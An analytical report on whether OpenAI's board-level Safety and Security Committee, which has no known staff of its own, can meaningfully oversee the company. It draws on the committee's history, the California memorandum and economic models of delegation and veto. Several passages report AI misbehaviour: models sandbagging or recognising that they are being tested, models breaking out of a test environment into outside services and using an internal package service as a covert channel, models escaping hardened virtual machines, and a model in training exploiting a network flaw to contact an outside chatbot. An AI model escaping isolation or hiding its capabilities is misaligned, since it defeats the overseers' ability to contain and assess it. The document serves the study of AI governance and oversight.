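# Can a safety committee without its own staff oversee a frontier AI developer?

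## What is a safety committee supposed to detect?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each of these three publishes a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Some developers also have a safety committee, a group above management that is formally responsible for overseeing the company's safety decisions. Its members usually come from the board of directors.

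OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the clearest case. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Later agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, analysed by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

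OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

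### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of data. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Staff test the model along the way, then use it in their own work before the company releases it. OpenAI described its version of this process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's process has three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

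| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Safety decisions at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Whether to start, continue or pause a training run; what to test for |
| Internal use | Employees, on real work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring | Whether to let the model out of isolation; what it may touch |
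| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the fact | Whether to release, to whom, and with which safeguards |

(Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are programs that judge requests or actions and block the dangerous ones.)

Internal use is a significant step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese press account of the same document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal use can also count as deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and an employee's coding work is a real-world task.

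The research stage carries its own risks. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Researchers also sometimes run these models in larger configurations than any customer would. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Models therefore have the least safety training at the stage furthest from a release review.

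Some of the most consequential safety decisions fall there too. On 7 August 2026, for example, after a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. By the end of that month, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

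A model may reach the public months after someone decided to start the large training run that produced it. A committee that reviewed only releases would learn of that decision after the run was over. Other developers have similar written commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that frameworks commonly provide for testing during training and both before and after deployment, and set conditions under which the developer would halt.

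### Three layers of people

The bottom layer consists of the safety teams, which design tests, build safeguards and respond to alerts. At OpenAI, a Preparedness team used to assess catastrophic risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. Constantin concluded that no single team has a full view of the risks any more. If that is right, somebody higher up has to assemble that view.

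A management group then advises executives. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from several functions. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report on each model in scope, with test results and anything that should affect how to read them. For models that cross a danger threshold, it also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The SAG then makes a recommendation, but the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and may do so without the SAG. That executive also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

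The SSC, a board committee, is the top layer. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership, while the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Oversight at other developers is less clearly layered. *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with no financial interest in the company) as the bodies that receive high-risk cases. For Google DeepMind, it lists several councils that review and approve responses to alerts.

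Information has to travel up through these layers, and people in each one choose what to pass on. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024) traced this route under an earlier version of OpenAI's framework and identified the SAG as the weak point. If the Preparedness team saw a risk and the SAG thought it was not a real problem, the SAG could recommend doing nothing. To check the CEO, the board needed facts from groups whose membership the CEO controlled. The CEO kept that power of appointment in the 2025 version.

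A developer knows more about its own conduct than the committee overseeing it does, which is called information asymmetry. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, because the people who run a test will always know more about it than the people who read the result. How much the asymmetry matters depends on what the committee has to find out.

### Four problems, and who sees them first

A safety committee is supposed to detect **dangerous capabilities that testing missed**. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance, and follows up with slower work, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. It treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques keep drawing out more. A model may also underperform on purpose (called sandbagging) or recognise that it is being tested,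 a difficulty OpenAI discusses in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

The evaluators are best placed to suspect that a test missed a dangerous capability, because they know how hard they tried to find it. Employees who use the model every day are next, because they may see it do something it supposedly couldn't. If neither group notices, the first sign will probably come from outside the company, after release. By the time a result reaches a board committee, it may be one line in a summary, which doesn't show whether a low score came from a harmless model or a weak test.

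A safety committee is supposed to detect safeguards that do not work. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, classifiers, monitoring and isolation, and any of them can fail while company documents still list it as in place. Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training run that used tools. The engineers who configured the monitors could have described that gap to anyone who asked. OpenAI later had its own models attack its isolation, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. The security staff who ran the exercise would have been the first to know. When a released model's safeguards fail, the first to notice are usually staff who review misuse, or an outsider who has worked out how to get past the refusals.

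**An incident during training or internal use.** In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models had been using an internal software-package service as a message board and as a route to the internet. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, according to 日本時事新聞. The early sign was a broken piece of infrastructure, which engineers notice and directors don't. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so no release review would have covered it.

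By the autumn, OpenAI's first checks for misalignment were automated. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response, from probes on a model's internal activity to automated investigation. On 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. Under the alert procedure OpenAI published in August, alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The SAG and the SSC are not among the groups alerted, which seems right for a response on that timescale.

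OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as sources of incident reports.

When **a company breaks its own safety framework**, the first to know are the people who did the work or were told to skip it. This might be an evaluator whose test was dropped from the schedule, or a SAG member who saw a decision go ahead without the report that should have come first. Sometimes only the executive who made the decision knows everything that happened. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern about a violation and promises to track and investigate it, but the company is then investigating itself.

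Breaches can also be hard to recognise, because the rules depend on judgment and on dates. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 18 August it reported that some Astra training and evaluation met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. To check this against the rule, an overseer would need to know when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The employees who wrote the safeguards know that date, but a director would have to think to ask for it. The overseer would also need to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level. OpenAI says it has treated models that way in the past.

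### Learning in time, and then acting

A safety committee's oversight consists of finding out what the company is doing about safety, judging it, and correcting it where necessary. A reasonable test is that oversight is meaningful if the committee would probably learn of a serious problem in time to act, and would then act. A committee that hears in time about only one serious problem in five can prevent at most one in five, even if it always acts, and a committee that never overrules management won't prevent any, however well informed it is.

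The time a committee has to detect a problem varies a lot. No board committee could have stopped the September run within two and a half hours, nor does one need to be able to. But OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and eleven days is long enough for a committee to ask what had gone wrong and whether the conditions for restarting were good enough. There was even more time to discover the gap in monitoring before July. A missed capability needs to be found before the model moves to its next stage, which may be internal use rather than release.

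A committee that fails the first half of the test will tend to rubber-stamp, meaning it approves management's proposals without information that could have changed its decision. Even diligent directors acting in good faith can do this if the material they receive includes only what supports the proposal. A long run of approvals doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a well-informed committee should also approve sound proposals.

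Committee staff are people whom the committee hires and directs, and who answer to it. A committee without such people is unstaffed, even if company employees brief it candidly and management provides help on request. An unstaffed committee could have all the arrangements OpenAI announced in 2024 (briefings from leadership, regular technical reports, and meetings with the safety and security teams), and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the SSC had its own staff.

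Staff would help mainly with the first half of the test. They could read the logs behind a summary score, ask evaluators how hard they had tried, or list the training runs that no monitor covered. They would help less with the second half, because whether directors will delay a valuable release depends mostly on the directors' duties, independence and nerve. Even so, directors would probably find it easier to say no to a chief executive if staff had worked out an alternative.

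## What powers, people and information do safety committees have now?

The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have grown much faster than its known resources. The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the company's chief executive. By October 2025 it had explicit authority to halt a release.

### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board set up its safety committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next flagship model. The board named four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety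 processes within 90 days. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

This version of the committee was obviously flawed as an overseer, because Altman would help write recommendations about his own company's conduct and then consider them again as a member of the full board. But the committee did have expertise. Its members included the head of preparedness, so directors could ask him how hard the evaluators had tried to draw out a dangerous capability.

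In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI's board made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee. Sam Altman, Bret Taylor and the five employees who had served on it were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee could now delay a release, together with the full board. OpenAI also made it responsible for approving a new safety framework with defined criteria for launches, and promised it reports on how models behaved after release.

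The change made the committee more independent but removed the members who were on the company's technical staff. They could now brief the committee only as employees of the company it was overseeing. The committee could have regained that expertise by hiring its own staff, but the September announcement mentions no staff or advisers for the committee.

| Date | Chair | Other members | Main power |
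| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor | D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman, five employees; Paul Nakasone from June | Recommend |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter | D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Delay a release, with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter | No change | Require safeguards or halt a release; approval right by contract |
| September 2026 | Kolter | Paul Christiano joins | No change |

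The October 2025 powers came out of a dispute over OpenAI's structure. Until then the nonprofit had managed the whole business and could order it to do anything. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no other control over the company, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview. Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which campaigned against the plan.

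State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so both states had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. They let a revised plan go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced parallel terms the next day.

Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, influences the company mostly by appointing and removing its directors. The main exception is safety and security, where the Foundation can still use the SSC to intervene directly in what the company does.

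### What the California memorandum provides

The memorandum, which the California Attorney General (2025) has published in full, is the best public guide to the committee's powers.

Clause 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when they act in that role. This should give some protection to a director who wants to delay a lucrative release, because shareholders would struggle to argue that the director had a duty to put their returns first.

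The rule belongs in the company's certificate of incorporation, so shareholders could also sue directors for breaking it. Whitmer explained that they would together need to hold 2% of the company. At the $852 billion valuation that Not For Private Gain gives for March 2026, that is about $17 billion of shares. If OpenAI goes public, $2 million of shares would be enough. Either way, someone outside the boardroom would first have to find out how the directors made their decision.

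Clause 9 makes the SSC responsible for overseeing and reviewing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". Including development matters because many of the riskiest decisions come during training. The clause also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

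An approval right could help the committee detect problems as well as stop them, because the company has to bring it any decision that needs approval. A committee that can only call a halt has to notice the decision first. How much the right helps depends on which actions need approval, which might include restarting a paused training run or switching off a monitor. The memorandum ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, but that practice isn't public. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets "safety and security" here, so outsiders can't tell what the committee gets to approve.

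Under clause 10, the SSC's chair, who must be a director of the Foundation and not of the company, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security.

Only the chair has this right. Of the other members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of the company, and Christiano is an observer on its board. So everyone on the committee should be able to see most of what the company's board sees.

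But the company's board also depends on management for information. Suppose an engineer finds that the monitors don't cover some training runs, and the finding goes no further than the Safety Advisory Group, the management body below the SSC. The company's directors wouldn't hear of it, so Kolter wouldn't find it in the board papers he has a right to see. Clause 10 stops management from telling one board and not the other, but it doesn't help if management tells neither.

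Under clause 11 the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has met the thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays. The clause doesn't mention training runs, although a pause in training might count as a safeguard or fall under the approval right in clause 9. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but not before changing its members or giving them less help.

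In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, still dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the power in clause 11 or that the SSC now belongs to a separate organisation from the company. An employee who checked it to find out who could overrule a release decision would have got an out-of-date answer.

### The clause about personnel

Clause 13 comes closest to providing staff. It requires a Support and Services Agreement under which the company supplies, free of charge, the personnel and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These can include company employees, operational support, AI models and access to advanced research, as long as the research arrangements preserve the value of the intellectual property. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement can't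 end without the Foundation's written consent.

This is a generous term. If Kolter wanted three engineers for a month to check which training runs the monitors covered, the Foundation could ask for them, and the company would have to provide them if the request was reasonable.

Clause 13 lets the Foundation demand staff but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't mention the SSC. The right belongs to the Foundation as a whole, and its board would settle any dispute. Nine of that board's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The borrowed engineers would presumably return to their old managers after the month, which gives them a reason to be tactful about what they find. To get people who answer only to the committee, the Foundation would have to hire them itself, which clause 13 neither requires nor prevents.

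*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades the company a year after the deal, treats proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement of the memorandum, but no clause requires it. Not For Private Gain is more careful and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 13 because the Foundation looks short of resources. That rating depends on whether the Foundation has made any requests, which isn't public. The company's duty is to meet reasonable requests, so if the Foundation has made none, the company hasn't refused anything. The more natural complaint would then be against the Foundation's board, for not using its right to ask.

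In clause 20 of the memorandum, California negotiated a right for its attorney general to hire experts to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost. The memorandum gives no equivalent right to the SSC, which has to judge whether a model is safe to release. The terms summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) give the Foundation access to the company's employees and technology, but the summary does not mention any staff for the SSC.

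The committee may have better terms in documents that OpenAI hasn't published. These include the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority, the contract behind the approval right, and the Support and Services Agreement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and disclose the relevant wording of the contract. Until OpenAI does, outsiders can judge the committee's powers only from the memorandum's description.

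### The members

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, bringing it to five members if nobody had left. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) incorrectly reported that he had joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

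The distinction matters because both states gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version of this requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which on a strict reading could mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh on the company, counts the requirement as met.

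Christiano adds considerable technical knowledge. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their output. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who could find the flaws in a technical evaluation. Of the others, D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nakasone is a retired US Army general, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel.

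Christiano also seems unlikely to treat approval as a formality. In a statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He hoped to bring "expertise and assistance" to the committee, which is some of what staff would provide, but a director who investigates issues himself is still one person with limited time.

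The Foundation says Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In that role he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it presumably also prevents him from learning about OpenAI's models through the government's tests and sharing that knowledge with the committee.

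The SSC appears to have fewer conflicts of interest than the full board. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the committee. His company, Quora, runs the chatbot platform Poe, a major OpenAI customer. According to documents from a court case cited in *OpenAI Report Card*, he also personally owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

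The four members were paid in 2024, although 80,000 Hours described them in 2025 as part-time volunteers. The "part-time" is fair. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, shows that in 2024 D'Angelo received $140,000, Seligman $127,500, Nakasone $99,030 and Kolter $53,494. Directors who weren't on the committee received similar amounts, so this was probably ordinary pay for board service. All of it came from "related" organisations rather than the nonprofit itself. That category covers the businesses the nonprofit controls, so the members were probably paid by the side of OpenAI that they were overseeing. This is normal for company directors, but less comfortable for a committee whose value lies in its independence.

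It is harder to say how much time the members put in. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, as reproduced by Grantable, lists an average of five hours a week for Lawrence Summers, a director who was not on the SSC. If all five current members put in the same, they would have 25 hours a week between them for committee work and their other board duties, less than one full-time employee. SSC members may well work longer than Summers did.

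Their remit is also very wide, so the members have to divide their time among very different problems. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". According to Fortune, these could range from AI that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction to a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health.

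### Does anyone work for the committee?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) almost certainly had no staff of its own in 2024, the year it gained the power to delay releases. The nonprofit it belonged to reported one employee that year in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual filing that US charities make. The nonprofit spent $14,076 on pay and benefits, nearly all of which went to its treasurer, and about 98% of its total spending went on grants. Any help the committee had must have come from the company or from outside advisers.

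The evidence for later years is weaker. In the introduction to its interview with Whitmer, 80,000 Hours stated that the SSC had "no permanent staff" in November 2025. Whitmer himself was more cautious, saying that he wasn't aware of any plans to hire staff for the committee and that leaving the work to four directors would be "a big failure mode". Not For Private Gain found that there was still no public evidence of such staff in September 2026. The two findings are not independent, because Whitmer is one of that report's five authors, and both rest on the absence of an announcement.

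We can be fairly confident from that absence that the SSC had no senior staff of its own by September 2026. In March 2026 the Foundation announced its first full-time hires, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to run grants on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen to run those on life sciences. An organisation that announces the heads of its grant programmes would probably also announce a head of safety oversight. We can be less sure that nobody helped the committee at all, because the Foundation might not announce an analyst, and the company could have lent the committee somebody under clause 13 without making it public.

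The Foundation also had no chief executive then, so it had no obvious full-time person to ask the company for engineers on the committee's behalf and follow up if they didn't arrive.

In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

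Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the board has lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That conclusion may be too strong, because the question was about research, and an organisation can oversee safety without doing research. Still, if all the safety experts work for the company, the SSC has to get its facts from the company unless it hires or borrows people who can check them.

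Lack of money is no longer a good explanation for why the SSC has no known staff of its own. The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of that year it had about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this is a stake in the company, which the Foundation can't spend directly. But in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and a committee staff costing $10 million would take at most 1% of that. The Foundation hired more people in 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that any of them worked for the SSC.

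### Other ways to arrange it

Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work differently. The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to choose directors, so it would usually have to act on a safety problem through the directors it had chosen. It is therefore a step further from release decisions than the SSC. The trustees still need good information, because they can't judge whether a director handled a case badly unless they know the details.

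Google DeepMind's internal councils are more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than the SSC. People inside the company can get information much more easily than outside directors can, but they answer to the management whose decisions they review. OpenAI's first committee, which included five employees and the chief executive, had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

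## Why is the power to stop a release not enough?

OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, but it has to decide when to do so using what company employees tell it. Economists have modeled arrangements in which one party has the right to decide and another has the facts since the 1960s, mostly with government departments and company boards in mind. The models are very simple, but they show what must be true before a right to refuse gives anyone control.

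### The overseen party knows the alternatives

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968; expanded into a book in 1971) describes a government bureau and the legislature that funds it. The head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget. The bureau offers a total output for a total budget, and the legislature can only accept or reject the offer. The legislature knows what the output is worth to it, but only the bureau can find out the lowest cost of producing it.

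Write V(Q) for the most the legislature would pay for a quantity Q, and C(Q) for the lowest cost of producing that quantity. The bureau chooses the Q that makes V(Q) as large as possible, subject to

V(Q) ≥ C(Q).

The bureau asks for the largest budget its funder will accept, provided it can deliver what it promises. In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000 and leave consumers with 5,000 of value beyond what they paid. The bureau produces about 167 units for 19,444 and leaves consumers with no value beyond that amount. The legislature could refuse the offer, but it would be no better off, so it pays.

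Under some conditions, the bureau's budget also contains waste. An analyst could find it, but Niskanen warned that the bureau "has no incentive to either know or reveal its minimum cost function". An outsider would have to work out those costs from detailed estimates of how the bureau operates.

Management can ask a safety committee to choose between releasing a model next week with the proposed safeguards and delaying it by three months. Perhaps a two-week delay and one more classifier would remove most of the risk. If only the engineers know that, the committee may reasonably approve next week's release.

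However, Conybeare pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its funder the full value of every unit. Niskanen also first assumed a passive funder but later relaxed that assumption, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013).

*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) keeps Niskanen's cost and value curves but changes who reveals its terms first. If the legislative committee hides what it would pay and makes the bureau state how much it would supply at each price, the bureau does best by reporting its true average cost. The committee can then buy the socially best amount at cost. On this account, much of the bureau's power comes from how the legislature chooses to oversee it.

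A safety committee could partly copy this by asking management for several release plans, with the delay and remaining risk of each, before hinting at which it would accept. But the developer has already published many of the thresholds in its safety framework, so the committee can't fully hide what it would accept. Also, Miller and Moe's bureau answers honestly because it wants a bigger budget at whatever price the legislative committee sets. Managers who want one particular release have less reason to describe the alternatives fairly.

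### Why advice gets vaguer

Management does brief the committee, so the next thing to ask is how much a briefing can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows some number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. The message costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that when interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

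Suppose that the risk of a release lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that management would always like the committee to act as if the risk were lower by an amount b. With the usual quadratic losses, a briefing can contain N distinct grades of risk only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The further apart the two sides are, the fewer grades the committee can believe. The briefing can have five grades if b is 0.02, but only two if b is 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, the briefing has a single grade and the committee learns nothing from it.

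With b at 0.1, the two grades are "low", which covers 0 to 0.7, and "high", which covers the rest. The boundary is at 0.7 because management is indifferent between the grades at that level of risk. It would like the committee to act as if the risk were 0.6, which is halfway between the grades' midpoints, 0.35 and 0.85. The reassuring grade is therefore the vaguer of the two.

Management doesn't lie in this model, and the committee isn't misled. When management calls a risk low, the risk is below 0.7. A bias of b doesn't require bad faith, since executives may sincerely accept more risk than directors would. Real executives also have reputations and legal duties that discourage false statements, so actual briefings should be more informative than they are in the model.

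*Accept or Reject*, a paper by Peter Norman Sørensen and co-authors, models a situation closer to a release decision because the principal can only say yes or no. The agent recommends every good project and some bad ones, but few enough bad ones that the principal still does best to accept. In this model, if the principal has no information of its own, the power to refuse makes no difference to the outcome, which is the same as if the agent had made the decision. The more biased the agent is, the more bad projects get through.

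Economists disagree about when keeping a veto is better than delegating a decision outright. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest between principal and agent is extreme. Marino replied in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* that a veto is better if it makes the agent drop poor proposals it would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are common enough.

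Marino's point is probably the best argument for a committee that can halt a release but has no staff. Executives may hold back a bad model because they don't want to defend it to Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. But this only works for problems the executives know about and expect the directors to spot. It doesn't help with a dangerous capability that the company's own tests missed.

### How a superior ends up approving everything

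*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model has a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, all of which look alike at first. The subordinate learns what each project is worth with probability e. The superior learns it with probability E, which takes effort g(E) that rises faster as E increases.

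Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project. When the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers the case where the superior knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers the case where she doesn't, and approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests. As long as α is above zero, approving is better for her than refusing, because refusing means doing nothing, which is worth zero. She has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the subordinate has the real authority.

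How hard she looks depends on

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more checking. In words, she checks until further checking costs more than it is worth. She does more of it when the stakes are high, and less when she trusts the subordinate or when her time is scarce. Committee staff would lower g′(E), so the same directors would find out more.

The model represents overload by giving the superior m matters to watch. The right-hand side becomes g′(m·E), because every matter draws on the same limited attention. If extra attention becomes harder to give in proportion to the attention already given, doubling the number of matters at least halves the attention each one gets. The superior then approves more proposals without knowing whether she would have chosen them, rather than refusing more. For the SSC, m is large because its remit covers all of safety and security.

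Adding directors may help less than expected. If several superiors share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave it to the others. Aghion and Tirole show that, with a quadratic cost of effort, the subordinate gains control as the number of superiors grows. Directors who each feel fully responsible would be less likely to leave the checking to others.

Time pressure also makes a cursory check more likely. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them, too late to do much except approve it. They also suggest that a subordinate with a bad project might propose it late, to leave less time for questions, though an alert superior could treat the lateness as a warning.

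In this model, more checking can reduce effort, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him works less hard to find good projects. An evaluator might similarly try less hard if committee staff were going to redo the work. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like and more checking improves behaviour. Skipping a test that the safety framework requires is also easy to recognise as misconduct, but it is harder to define in advance what would count as an inadequate search for a capability that nobody has thought of.

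Approving everything makes sense only if α is above zero, meaning that an unchecked proposal is on average better than nothing. That may be false when a bad release could do enormous harm. If α is below zero, an uninformed committee should refuse everything, which is no better a use of its power than approving everything.

### What an independent check is worth

As an illustration, suppose one release in ten has a serious problem. Management's briefing reveals 60% of these problems and contains no false alarms. Blocking a release causes a loss of 1, whether or not the release is sound, and releasing a model with a serious problem causes a loss of 30. Blocking therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a problem is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

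Out of 100 releases, ten have a problem. Briefings reveal six of these problems, and the committee blocks those releases. The other 94 releases have clean briefings, but four of them also have a problem. The chance of a problem after a clean briefing is therefore 4/94, or about 4.3%. That is above the 3.3% threshold for blocking, so the committee should block these releases too. It ends up blocking everything, at an expected cost of 1 per release, as it should have done with no briefings at all. The briefings are accurate, but they don't help the committee because they never change its decision.

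A committee that blocked every release probably wouldn't last long. If it gave in and approved whenever the briefing was clean, its expected loss would be 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.26 per release, which is worse than blocking every release.
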